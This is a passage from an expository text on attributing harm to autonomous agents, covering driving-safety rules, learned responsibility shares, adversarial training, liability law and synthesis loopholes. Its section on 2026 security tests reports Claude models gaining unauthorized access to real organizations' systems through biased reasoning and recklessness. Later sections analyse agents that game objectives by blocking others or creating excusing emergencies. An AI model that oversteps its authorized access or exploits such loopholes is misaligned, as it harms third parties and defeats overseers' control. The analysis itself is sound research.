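Hidden pedestrians are a harder problem because any parked car could conceal a child. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that nobody will jump out from behind one. They express such assumptions as limits on how fast hidden road users can move, and these limits can vary by place. Under the general assumption, Waymo's car in Santa Monica would not have had to slow down for the girl before she became visible. A regulator who assumed that hidden children could move faster near schools would have required it to slow down earlier. Koopman and Waymo had the same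 disagreement about where the comparison should start, but here a public body could settle it before the crash.

### Accidents between other people

The formal version of the fifth rule covers only collisions that involve the car itself, though the rule seems to require a car to prevent any accident it can. The formal version is narrower because all the duties in RSS hold between two agents at a time. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) expresses part of RSS in deontic logic, a formal logic of obligations, and shows that RSS permits a car to facilitate accidents between others. For example, a car that keeps braking may make the driver behind brake too, until a third car runs into that driver.

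Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limit the duties in this way because a car that also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind could have to accelerate for one neighbor and brake for another. Also, repeated braking would do no damage if everyone kept a safe distance. But on real roads people follow too closely, and a car can foresee this. A counterfactual comparison that lets the other drivers respond would count the accident against the car that kept braking, so a designer might use it alongside the rules.

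Writing the rules in logic also revealed ambiguities. The third rule, originally "right of way is given, not taken", could mean that a car must not proceed unless everyone else has given way. If a car then skids into a junction and can't stop, it can meet this obligation only by making everyone else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore reword the rule so that a car must not proceed if it hasn't received the right of way. They leave out the fourth and fifth rules because they consider them too vague to formalize.

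### Standards and current use

In 2022, Hasuo described efforts to bring RSS into international standards, notably IEEE 2846, which covers the assumptions behind safety models for automated driving. Hasuo also described a practical way to combine the rules with a learned driving system. The learned system drives until it is about to get closer than the safe distance. A simple controller then carries out the proper response and hands control back once the distance is safe. Nobody has to verify the learned system, but this protects only in situations where someone has written and proved a rule, and there are a huge number of driving situations.

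Researchers were still building on RSS in 2026. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test situations, describes RSS as widely adopted and its distances as intentionally conservative. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses it to assess driving services. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) applies the distance rule to aircraft in urban air corridors, and warns that the rule doesn't guarantee good traffic flow. These papers show that RSS is a common reference point in research, but not that regulators require it or that cars on the road obey it.

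### Splitting one safety condition into shares

RSS gives each agent a separate duty. Another approach starts with one safety condition for the whole group and divides it. A control barrier function h measures how far the agents are from a violation, and is negative once they are in one. The condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it is used up.

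With several agents, the change in h depends on what all of them do. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, split the condition with what they call responsibility-aware control barrier functions. Let cᵢ be agent i's own contribution to dh/dt, and D the change that would happen if nobody acted. Each of the N agents must then satisfy

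cᵢ + (α(h) + D)/N ≥ γᵢ.

The number γᵢ is the agent's extra responsibility. It is zero for an even split, positive for an agent that must do more, and negative for one that may do less. The γᵢ must add up to at least zero. If every agent meets its own condition, adding the conditions gives the original one, so the group stays safe.

Suppose two robots drive toward each other in a corridor and control their speeds directly. Let h be the distance between them beyond the required minimum, currently 4 meters, and let α(h) be 0.5h. Their combined speed may then be at most 2 meters per second. If they split this evenly, each may drive at 1. If γ is 0.5 for robot 1 and −0.5 for robot 2, robot 1 may drive at 0.5 and robot 2 at 1.5. If robot 1 instead had to be safe whatever robot 2 did, and robot 2 could reach 3 meters per second, robot 1 would have to back away at 1 meter per second. Cosner and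 colleagues want to avoid such overcaution, but safety then depends on the other agent keeping to its own limit.

### Learning the shares from human drivers

Cosner and colleagues estimated values for γ from recordings of human driving in Boston. They trained a neural network to choose the largest shares of responsibility that the recorded drivers' actions would still mostly satisfy. This method treats whatever care the drivers took as a duty, although the recordings can't show whether a driver slowed down out of duty or preference. The network gave more responsibility to a car behind than to one in front, and more to a car waiting at an intersection than to one already crossing.

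They then tested the shares in 120 simulated scenes of 10 seconds each. A controller imitated human driving but accelerated too much, and a safety filter corrected it.

| Condition in the filter | Violated by recorded human driving (%) | Safety violations (%) | Time off the road (%) | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 43.99 | 0.833 | 1.48 | 290.21 |
| Even split | 8.13 | 2.50 | 0.59 | 309.21 |
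| Learned shares | 9.51 | 0.833 | 0.54 | 307.84 |

The learned shares were as safe as the worst-case condition and let the car travel almost as far as the even split did. But if the percentages count scenes, the difference in safety is between one scene and three, which could easily be chance. The researchers also used the shares to analyze two crashes, though they call this analysis subjective. In one crash, a car turned onto a road in front of a second car, which kept accelerating, and they judged the second car ultimately culpable.

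*Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) defines responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from its desired action. The model multiplies the square of each agent's departure by a weight γᵢ and finds the safe actions that minimize the sum. A smaller γ means more responsibility, the reverse of the 2023 convention. Suppose both robots in the corridor have a desired speed of 2 meters per second. If γ is 0.25 for robot 1 and 0.75 for robot 2, robot 1 slows by 1.5 meters per second and robot 2 by 0.5, which gives the same speeds as before, 0.5 and 1.5.

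An observer who sees only those speeds has to guess what the robots wanted. If robot 1 had wanted to drive at only 1 meter per second, each robot would have given up 0.5 meters per second and they would be equally responsible. Remy and colleagues wrote formulas by hand for what drivers want and acknowledge that it is unclear how to do better.

The data came from pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. When a faster car came from behind and overtook, the model gave it less responsibility than the slower car, which had yielded. When the cars started side by side at the same speed, sometimes one driver went first and sometimes the other. In these cases, the model assigned equal shares of responsibility in every position, which described neither kind of behavior.

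Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, address this by predicting a probability distribution over the shares, so their model can represent an even chance that either driver yields. They trained and tested it on five minutes of traffic at one intersection, filmed by a drone. Since nobody knows the true shares, they checked how well the shares predicted the cars' movements over the next second. Five versions of the model had average errors of 0.18 to 0.22 meters, compared with 0.41 for assuming that drivers do what they want. A similar network that predicted the drivers' actions directly, without shares, had an error of 0.14.

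Of the five versions, the two with the lowest average errors had learned to give every car the same share in every situation, because most cars drove at a constant speed. So accurate predictions are weak evidence that the shares are right. The researchers' other evidence is that the shares matched their own intuition in a scene with three cars.

### Custom and justification

A learned share describes what drivers usually do. This somewhat affects what they owe one another, since people rely on custom and a car that ignores it will surprise them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want their rules to match how people understand the duty of care, which they say changes with social norms.

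The lane-swapping data show why custom isn't enough. The slower drivers may have yielded because they thought the faster ones had a right to go first or because they were afraid of a crash, and the responsibility shares would be the same either way. By this measure, a driver who never gives way has little responsibility because everyone else adjusts, so a robot trained to match that driver's share would learn to push in.

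It seems better to use learned shares to predict what other drivers will do, and to set the robot's own duty by an openly defended rule. The 2023 condition allows this because the extra responsibilities may add up to more than zero. If a robot in the corridor has a γ of −0.5 by custom, its designer can raise γ to zero. The robot then drives at 1 meter per second instead of 1.5, which leaves the pair some room to spare if the other robot does less than its share.

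## Deciding how much of an adversary's harm to count against the agent

The proof that RSS prevents collisions assumes that everyone obeys the rules, which an adversary does not intend to do. How much of the resulting harm should count against the agent depends partly on how the adversary causes it.

An adversary may act independently of anything the agent has done. Suppose a vandal who tips over delivery robots for fun pushes one into the path of a cyclist. The robot didn't provoke the vandal, so any harm should count against it only if it could have prevented that harm, perhaps by taking a busier street.

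The agent may also provoke the attack. If the robot forces its way through a bus queue and an angry passenger kicks it into the cyclist, the passenger is responsible for the kick, but there would have been no kick if the robot had waited. A baseline that lets other people respond to the robot's conduct counts this harm against it. (The next section discusses agents that provoke others in order to be excused.)

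Finally, an adversary may use the agent to cause harm. Suppose a thief sends the robot a fake order that seems to come from the depot, and the robot drives through a shop's glass door. The robot's action is a cause of the damage, and the designer has to decide how far the deception excuses the robot. If nothing distinguished the order from a real one, the robot has little blame in Chockler and Halpern's sense. If no depot would send such an order, the robot should have checked it.

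### An exempt harm becomes a target

Suppose someone sends the robot a fake order on every run. The order succeeds 30% of the time, or 5% of the time if the robot first checks with the depot. A successful attack causes a harm of 20, and the time lost by checking counts as 2 on the same scale. The expected harm from the attack is therefore 6 without checking and 1 with it. The table shows what the robot does under three rules.

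| Harm counted against the robot | Score if it checks | Score if it doesn't | Choice | Actual expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None from attacks | −2 | 0 | Doesn't check | 6 |
| All | −2 − 1 = −3 | −6 | Checks | 1 |
| Only what checking would have avoided | −2 | −(6 − 1) = −5 | Checks | 1 |

Exempting attacks spares the robot 2 but leaves other people 5 worse off. The other two rules, counting all harm and counting only avoidable harm, lead to the same precaution, but they can differ on whether the robot should go out at all. If a run is worth 2.5, the robot stays home when all harm counts and goes out when only avoidable harm does. As with activity levels in an earlier section, the better choice depends on whether the thief would do the same damage without this robot.

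So far, the attacks could be random faults. But an adversary, unlike ice, can seek out careless robots. Suppose the thief gains as much as the victims lose, minus 3 per attempt, mostly for the risk of getting caught. Attacking a robot that doesn't check is then worth 6 − 3 = 3 to the thief, but attacking one that checks is worth 1 − 3 = −2. The thief leaves the second robot alone, so checking prevents the whole harm of 6. A replay that repeats the recorded attack against the default policy would count only 5 of that 6, because in the replay the thief attacks either way.

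An adversary can also adapt to the attribution rule. Suppose there are two kinds of attack, fake orders and blinding the camera, with the same success rates, harm and cost of prevention. The designer counts only the harm from fake orders, so the robot guards only against those. If the two were equally common random faults, this would reduce the expected harm from 6 to 3.5. But a thief who notices the gap will always blind the camera, so the expected harm stays at 6 and the robot's precaution, which costs 2, prevents none of it.

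For the same reason, past attack rates are a poor guide to whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose checking loses 2 on every run and prevents a loss of 5 on each run with an attack. If the attack rate is fixed, checking is worthwhile only when attacks come on more than 40% of runs. If they have come on 10% so far, checking appears to lose 2 per run and save an average of 0.5, so the designer leaves it out. But thieves may attack on every run once they learn this by watching the agent, as the teenager with the skateboard learned about the robot's brakes. Leaving out the check then loses 5 per run to save 2.

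### Training against the worst case

A designer who can't predict how often attacks will come can assume the worst. In worst-case, or minimax, training, the agent looks for the policy π that does best against the most damaging opponent ν:

maximize over π the minimum over ν of J(π, ν).

For a safety constraint, the corresponding condition is that J_c(π, ν) ≤ d for every opponent ν that the designer allows. Under this method, the agent is responsible for all harm, including the worst that other parties or the environment could cause, so there is no attribution of harm to separate sources.

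The opponent is usually a second learning agent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) describes the standard form as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. During training, the adversary disturbs the agent's actions, its observations or the way its surroundings behave. This exposes the agent to difficult situations and helps it cope when reality differs from the simulator. But the paper also cites findings that the training can be unstable even in simple problems, and that it can't reliably avoid catastrophes because it doesn't explicitly account for risk.

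*TCRL* (2026) applies worst-case training to agents with safety constraints. It estimates the worst safety cost that could follow from each state and trains agents against disturbances that build on one another over time. In its experiments, the trained agents withstood these disturbances and also stayed safe under independent ones.

A pessimistic assumption can be right against an adversary that adapts. In the example, an opponent who can choose whether to attack will always attack, so the robot compares −3 with checking to −6 without it, and checks every order. The assumption becomes too conservative when real opponents are weaker or rarer than the robot assumes. If attacks come on 10% of runs and nobody is likely to learn that the robot doesn't check, a run worth 2.5 has an expected value of 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9 without checking. A robot that assumes the worst case would expect to lose 0.5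 even if it checked, so it would stay home.

Giving the imagined opponent powers that no real attacker has is also a mistake, because an excessively pessimistic model can make an agent less careful as well as more timid. Suppose the opponent chooses whether each attack succeeds as well as whether to make one. When the robot checks, an attack still has a 5% chance of succeeding, and this opponent can always make it succeed. The robot then expects to lose 22 if it checks and 20 if it doesn't, so it stops checking.

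Treating everything outside the agent as hostile lets the opponent combine hazards that rarely occur together. If ice, a sensor fault and a reckless cyclist each occur on one run in ten, independently, all three occur together on one run in a thousand. Worst-case training prepares the agent for that combination on every run. If some combination makes a violation unavoidable, the multiplier again grows without bound.

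The designer should probably let the imagined opponent control only what a real attacker could, and sample weather and faults at their estimated probabilities. The opponent should keep learning during training so that it finds the gaps a real attacker would. The designer can then count against the agent only the harm beyond what a good default policy would have allowed against an attacker who could adapt to it. This keeps the incentive to take precautions without penalizing the agent for attacks that no precaution would stop.

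### Intervening acts in law

Courts have long had to decide when one person's carelessness still counts as a cause of harm that someone else then does. English law calls conduct that breaks the chain of causation between the carelessness and the harm a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act.

The leading example is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). In 1962, three officers took a group of trainees from a borstal, a British institution for young offenders, to an island in Poole Harbour. The officers had orders to keep the trainees under control but went to bed instead. Seven trainees escaped, took a yacht and ran it into another, which they boarded and damaged further. All seven had criminal records, and five had escaped from borstals before. The owners of the second yacht sued the government, which argued that no one is liable for the wrongs of another independent adult.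 The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, assumed these facts were true and held that the officers could owe the owners a duty of care.

Lord Reid, one of the judges, wrote that the officers were liable for being careless when they knew it would probably lead to damage of this kind, not for what the trainees did. The same idea supports the rule that counts only avoidable harm, because the officers answer for failing to take a precaution that would have stopped the trainees.

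The judgment treats human acts differently from natural events. When the chain of events was purely physical, Lord Reid required only that the kind of damage be foreseeable. A human act in the chain must have been "something very likely to happen", or it counts as a new cause. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, Lord Reid explained, but nobody would call that the probable result. The same test applies whether the act is innocent or criminal. Lord Reid relied partly on a Scottish case of 1889, in which a promoter advertised a balloon descent and a crowd rushed into a neighboring field and destroyed the crops. The promoter couldn't escape the claim by blaming the crowd, because the advertisement would attract one.

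This test would make a poor training rule if a designer copied it directly. Suppose attacks occur on only 1% of runs, but a successful one causes a harm of 2,000. With the same success rates as before, checking orders reduces expected harm by 0.01 × 0.25 × 2,000 = 5, at a loss of 2. The precaution is clearly worthwhile, but the test would exempt the robot because an attack is not very likely. The exemption could make attacks more common. An objective should weight the probability of an attack by the harm it would do, and should use the probability that would hold if attackers knew the agent's policy.

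Other parts of the judgment guard against overcaution. Lord Reid saw no legal duty to help a stranger merely because one is nearby, although there may be a moral one. He also accepted that borstal authorities have to weigh the neighbors' safety against the value of giving trainees some freedom, and found no liability where they use that discretion with due care. Keeping every trainee locked up would be equivalent to worst-case training. The three officers couldn't rely on this argument, because they had no discretion and had ignored their orders.

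### Article 13 of the EU product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets rules for compensating people harmed by defective products, and it counts software as a product. Under Article 13(1), a company's liability is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. Article 13(2) lets a court reduce or remove the liability if the injured person was also at fault.

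Under Article 13, if a hacker exploits a security flaw that makes a delivery robot defective, and the robot injures a pedestrian, the manufacturer owes the pedestrian full compensation. National law governs how the manufacturer and the hacker then divide the loss between them. The rule protects the victim from having to pursue a hacker whom nobody can find. A training penalty has no victim to compensate, so Article 13 is not a reason to count all of an attack's harm against the agent.

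The manufacturer is liable only if the product was defective, and a successful attack doesn't by itself prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and safety-related cybersecurity requirements, among other things.

Suppose a court would find a robot defective if it doesn't check its orders, and safe enough if it does. A manufacturer that leaves out the check then faces an expected liability of up to 6, while one that includes it pays 2 and owes nothing for the attacks that still succeed. This is close to the rule that counts only avoidable harm, but the liability can be slightly higher. Without the check, 30 in 100 attacks succeed, and 5 of those would have succeeded even with it (assuming that checking never helps an attacker). To avoid liability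 for those 5, the manufacturer would have to show that the defect made no difference, because under Article 10 a court presumes a causal link when the damage is typical of the defect.

The directive also partly accounts for adversaries who adapt. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Under Article 11, this defense fails if the defect comes from a lack of software updates needed for safety, as long as the manufacturer could have supplied them. So a manufacturer can be liable if it ignores a new method of attack. It still has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

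The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text gave December 9, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May. The rules cover injury to people, damage to their property and loss of their data, but not damage to property used only for professional purposes, so the company that owns the wrecked ticket machine would have to rely on other law.

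### Direct and facilitated harm

AI developers face the problem of an adversary who uses the agent as a tool whenever someone asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. Anthropic has published its approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and conduct it wants from its AI model, Claude, and which it uses in training.

The constitution generally treats direct harm as worse than facilitated harm, which occurs through someone else's free actions. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what someone asks it to do. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is likewise worse than one who does so on the client's instructions. But the constitution allows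 that all four may have acted wrongly, so facilitated harm still counts against the agent.

Whether Claude is the immediate cause of a harm is only one of the factors the constitution lists. Others include how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented, and how much difference Claude's help makes, which is less when the information is freely available. If a user lies to get help, at least part of the responsibility shifts to the user. Claude has behaved reasonably if it did its best based on a sensible interpretation of the information it had.

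That excuse alone would be easy to exploit, since anyone can invent a good reason for a request. Under the constitution, Claude should therefore imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best single response to all of them. Suppose 999 of them would each gain 1 unit of benefit from an answer, and one would use it to do 5,000 units of harm. If that person could find the same information elsewhere nine times out of ten, answering adds only 500 units of expected harm for a gain of 999, so Claude should answer. Suppose attackers then learn that this wording works, and ten of the 1,000 senders are malicious. Answering then adds 5,000 units of expected harm for a gain of 990, so Claude should refuse.

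The numbers are invented, but the constitution also concludes that Claude's decisions are more like policies than individual choices. It says that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to hurt others, and that users may split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. But it also says that a refusal isn't automatically safe, because it can withhold something valuable, and that Claude need not act as the last line of defense, since Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude have their own safeguards.

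The constitution gives no weights for these factors, so two people could apply it to the same request and disagree. It is a guide to judgment, so a designer who needs a numerical penalty would still have to choose the numbers.

### The misconfigured tests of 2026

A false context can also arise by mistake, without an adversary. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' computer systems during security tests built by an outside company. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

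Anthropic reported three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. At the time, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling their surroundings simulated. In September, Anthropic revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and judged the models' conduct misaligned. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to continue even when this could do harm.

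The misconfiguration passes the but-for test, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. The models' conduct also passes, because a model that had stopped at the first clear signs of a real system would not have caused the harm. Neither party's mistake cancels the other's, but how far the false instructions excuse the models is harder to judge and depends on what the models should have concluded from the evidence.

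Anthropic examined this most closely for Claude Mythos 5, whose conduct it considered the most worrying. Its researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. Comparing these figures gives a rough measure of the gap between what the agent believed and what it ought to have believed. Chockler and Halpern's account of blame leaves the evaluator to determine that gap.

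The researchers also restarted the run just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and changed the evidence about whether its target was real. Clearer signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the harmful step in about 45% of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan completely, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of runs. If the false belief had been the main reason for the model's conduct, weakening that belief should have changed the conduct more.

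The other models' actions were easier to excuse. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed it to attack. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it wasn't, and stopped when it later recognized a real company. Its stopping may have been luck, since it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of repeats from that point. But when researchers gave it an explicit way to end a broken test without penalty, it always quit soon after its assigned target went offline, which suggests that the lack of such an option in the original test was part of the problem.

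These experiments are counterfactual queries about an agent's own reasoning, and they have weaknesses. The edited runs couldn't fully reproduce the original environment, and after each restart the model could still see its earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged it to continue. AI models did much of the grading. Anthropic was also judging its own product, although it has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

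A comparison between models supports the September judgment. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An AI auditor was trying to draw out bad behavior, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary use. But the models faced the same kind of situation, so a faulty test can't explain the whole difference between them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access.

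Some of the responsibility lies in training. Anthropic had built practice tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It left these tasks out of training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, a version trained with a wider range of such tasks had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. The designer creates the obstacle in these tasks, but any attempt to get around it still counts against the model.

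## Preventing the agent from shifting blame

If an agent's objective excuses some harms, the agent can gain by creating the conditions that excuse them. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers et al., 2014) gives the example of a coach who promises a team's owners that the team will win a match, provided that no player is injured. The coach can keep this promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

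Their subject is reactive synthesis, in which software builds a controller automatically from a formal specification. A specification usually contains assumptions, which the designer takes for granted about the environment, and guarantees, which the system must then ensure. (In this field, the environment includes other agents.) Standard synthesis looks for a system that satisfies

assumptions → guarantees.

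If a system only has to behave correctly when certain assumptions hold, it can meet that requirement by making the assumptions false. For example, suppose a safety objective counts a collision against a delivery robot only when everyone else was obeying the traffic rules. The robot can then meet its objective, even if it collides with someone, by provoking a cyclist into breaking a rule.

### Requests that nobody grants

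Bloem and colleagues show the problem in a small specification, in which the environment sends requests r and the system answers with grants g:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

Here G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next step", and ¬r W g means that no request comes until a grant does. The assumption is that the environment keeps making requests forever, but waits for a grant after each one before making another. The system must grant every request at the next step.

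A system that never grants a request satisfies this specification because it forces the environment to break an assumption. After its first request, the environment must either send another request without receiving a grant, which breaks the assumption that it waits for one, or never send one again, which breaks the assumption that requests keep coming.

Bloem and colleagues compare ways of ranking the possible outcomes. Only the order of the numbers matters. Applied to the coach, the rankings are:

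| Outcome | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody injured, win | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Player injured, win | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Nobody injured, loss | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Player injured, loss | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the standard ranking, a loss with an injured player is as good as a win. The error-resilient ranking gives the coach a reason to keep trying to win after an injury, but a coach who is about to lose still does better by injuring someone. The cooperative ranking removes that incentive by placing a loss without an injury above a loss with one.

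None of the rankings depends on who caused the injury. If a designer used the cooperative numbers as a training reward, the coach would also lose points when an opponent's tackle injured a player, and might keep the best players on the bench. A better question would be whether the coach left the players able to finish the match unhurt.

### Two robots in a maze

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, apply this idea to a problem they found in the output of slugs, a standard synthesis tool. Their maze has two rows of three cells, joined only at the middle column. One robot starts at the lower right and must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. The designer assumes that another robot, which starts at the lower left, will keep returning to the lower left and upper right. Each moves at most one cell at a time and can't enter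 an occupied cell.

In one strategy that works for both robots, the first waits until the other has gone up and reached its corner, then goes up to its own. Slugs produced a different strategy, in which the first robot moves into the lower left corner once the other has gone up, and stays there forever. The other robot can't return to that corner, so the assumption fails, and the first robot no longer has to visit anything. If the other robot delays at the start, the first stays in the middle passage instead.

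Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement called non-conflictingness. At every point in every run, the environment must still be able to continue in a way that meets the assumptions about what keeps happening. The system must also meet its guarantees whenever those assumptions hold. So if the other robot visits its corners whenever it can, both robots reach their goals.

No property of single runs can express this requirement. Suppose the agent has a harmless strategy, under which the other robot circles a block and can turn off to its goal on any lap, and a blocking strategy, under which the other robot can only keep circling. The harmless strategy also allows the other robot to circle forever. A test that judges runs one at a time and accepts every run of the harmless strategy must therefore accept the blocking strategy too.

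The usual cost in a constrained decision process is a sum over one run, so it has the same limitation. To check for blocking, a designer has to look at what the other robot could have done, for instance by reloading recorded states in a simulator and searching for a way through.

The new algorithm has the same order of complexity as the standard one, growing with the square of the number of states when it handles states in sets. In practice it was about ten times slower. In a maze with three columns and 20 rows, it took 201 seconds instead of 21 and produced a strategy with 5,799 states instead of 64. But the standard tool's strategies were small because they blocked the other robot in every maze where this was possible. When Majumdar and colleagues let the other robot jump over the first and move two cells at a time, so that nothing could block it, the standard strategy for the same maze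 grew to 3,926 states, and the new algorithm's had 6,000.

Non-conflictingness requires only that some way through remains, and the other robot may not be able to use it. In an example from Majumdar and colleagues, the other robot has to go back to the lower left to recharge before it can continue to the upper right. Their strategy leaves the upper right open but blocks the way back to the lower left. A designer who knows that the robot needs to recharge has to include that in the model.

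### Other ways to close the loophole

A simpler remedy changes the meaning of the implication. Under strict implication, the system must keep its safety guarantees, which forbid particular events, for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out the silent system in the request example, because that system misses the deadline for a grant before the environment breaks any rule. But Bloem and colleagues show that the silent system passes again if it only has to grant each request eventually, because it then has no deadline to miss.

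They also describe assumption-preserving systems, which never prevent the environment from meeting its assumptions. One way to get such a system is to use only assumptions that the environment can meet whatever the system does. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2018) proves that, for a broad class of specifications, these are exactly the assumptions that no controller can falsify. Before building anything, a designer can test an assumption by swapping the roles and checking whether the environment has a strategy that guarantees it. This test is strict enough to reject the assumption in the maze, because the first robot can block the other, even though a good strategy exists.

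The assumption can also include an exception for when the system breaks its own rules. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, discuss a system that must eventually grant every request but must not grant one just after a cancel signal. An environment that cancels forever makes this impossible. Assuming that it never cancels would make the task possible, but the resulting system would ignore the cancel signal. One of their better assumptions requires the environment to eventually stop canceling if a request is waiting. This requirement ends as soon as the system breaks its own rule, so the system can't use its own violation to make the environment violate the assumption.

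*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) ranks systems by how well they cooperate. In its example, an IT provider promises to repair or replace a customer's broken computer, as long as traffic jams eventually clear. The worst provider that still keeps this promise blocks the road itself and does nothing. A better one sends a technician and leaves the road open. Another delivers a new computer every time but blocks the road, so it keeps its promise while harming everyone else.

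Their method builds a controller that always aims for the highest level of cooperation it can reach, and moves up a level when the environment makes this possible. Non-conflictingness corresponds to one of these levels. The method covers more kinds of specification than the maze algorithm, but its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, as in standard synthesis for the same logic.

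A safety objective can also excuse an agent for too long. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) point out in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* that a controller may behave arbitrarily once an assumption has failed. In one of their examples, a device shares out access to a communication channel on the assumption that nobody ever locks the channel, so after a single lock it has no further obligations. If the assumption is instead that every lock eventually ends, the device must still meet all its guarantees. A safety objective for the delivery robot should likewise excuse only the harm that a cyclist's mistake explains, not everything the robot does for the rest of the run.

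### Creating the emergency

A synthesis tool searches every strategy, so it finds a loophole if there is one. A learning agent learns to exploit the loophole only if it comes across it during training and gets more reward by using it. The invented numbers below illustrate where attribution rules create an incentive to exploit a loophole, but they don't measure how often trained agents respond to that incentive.

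The delivery robot can enter a state where a violation is inevitable, leaving it no better action. If it enters the icy alley fast, it hits the wall with an energy of 2.5 joules per kilogram even if it brakes as hard as it can. Suppose the robot knows about the ice and could avoid the crash by entering slowly. Suppose also that the penalty is 1 for each joule per kilogram and 1 for the time lost by entering slowly. If the rule compares the robot's conduct with hard braking only once the robot is in the alley, a fast entry followed by hard braking counts as harmless, so the robot scores 0 for crashing and −1 for entering slowly.

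Starting the comparison before the robot makes the fatal choice fixes this. At the entrance, slowing down would still have worked, so the whole 2.5 counts and the slow entry is better. Starting at the depot would encourage the robot to be overcautious. A sensible place to start is the last state in the viability kernel. If a van then pushed the robot out of the kernel, it would usually have done the same under the default policy, so the harm wouldn't count.

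Vaskov and colleagues' N-step comparison starts from every state the robot visits, including the entrance. But the replay has to be long enough to reach the collision. The robot hits the wall about 1.5 seconds after entering, and with steps of a tenth of a second, a five-step replay covers only the first third of that time. The comparison relies on the neural network's estimate for the rest.

An agent can also deliberately bring about the conditions for an exception to a rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance. In one example, a tram is allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, becomes late, and then speeds legally.

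In Alcaraz's repair, the agent learns how each action affects the chance that an exception will apply. The agent is responsible for the exception if another available action would have made it less likely. The method records this responsibility, so the tram's later speeding counts against it. A car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the road is not responsible for the exception, since it did nothing to put the obstacle there.

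### Leaving the harmful step to someone else

Suppose the robot has to get a parcel across a busy road. If it crosses by itself, it has a 2% chance of a collision. It can also hand the parcel to a courier on a scooter, whose chance of a collision is 6%. The penalty for a collision is 500, and the rule assigns it to whoever was carrying the parcel.

| Choice | Counted against the robot | Actual expected harm |
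|---|---|---|
| Robot crosses | 10 | 10 |
| Courier crosses | 0 | 30 |

Handing the parcel to the courier triples the expected harm. To remove the robot's incentive to do this, the designer can compare both choices with a baseline in which the parcel stays in the depot and the courier stays off the road. The designer then counts an expected harm of 10 against the robot if it crosses the road and 30 if the courier does. If the courier's risk were only 1%, the same rule would count 5 and correctly encourage the robot to delegate. If the courier is also a learning agent, the designer can count the collision against the courier as well as the robot.

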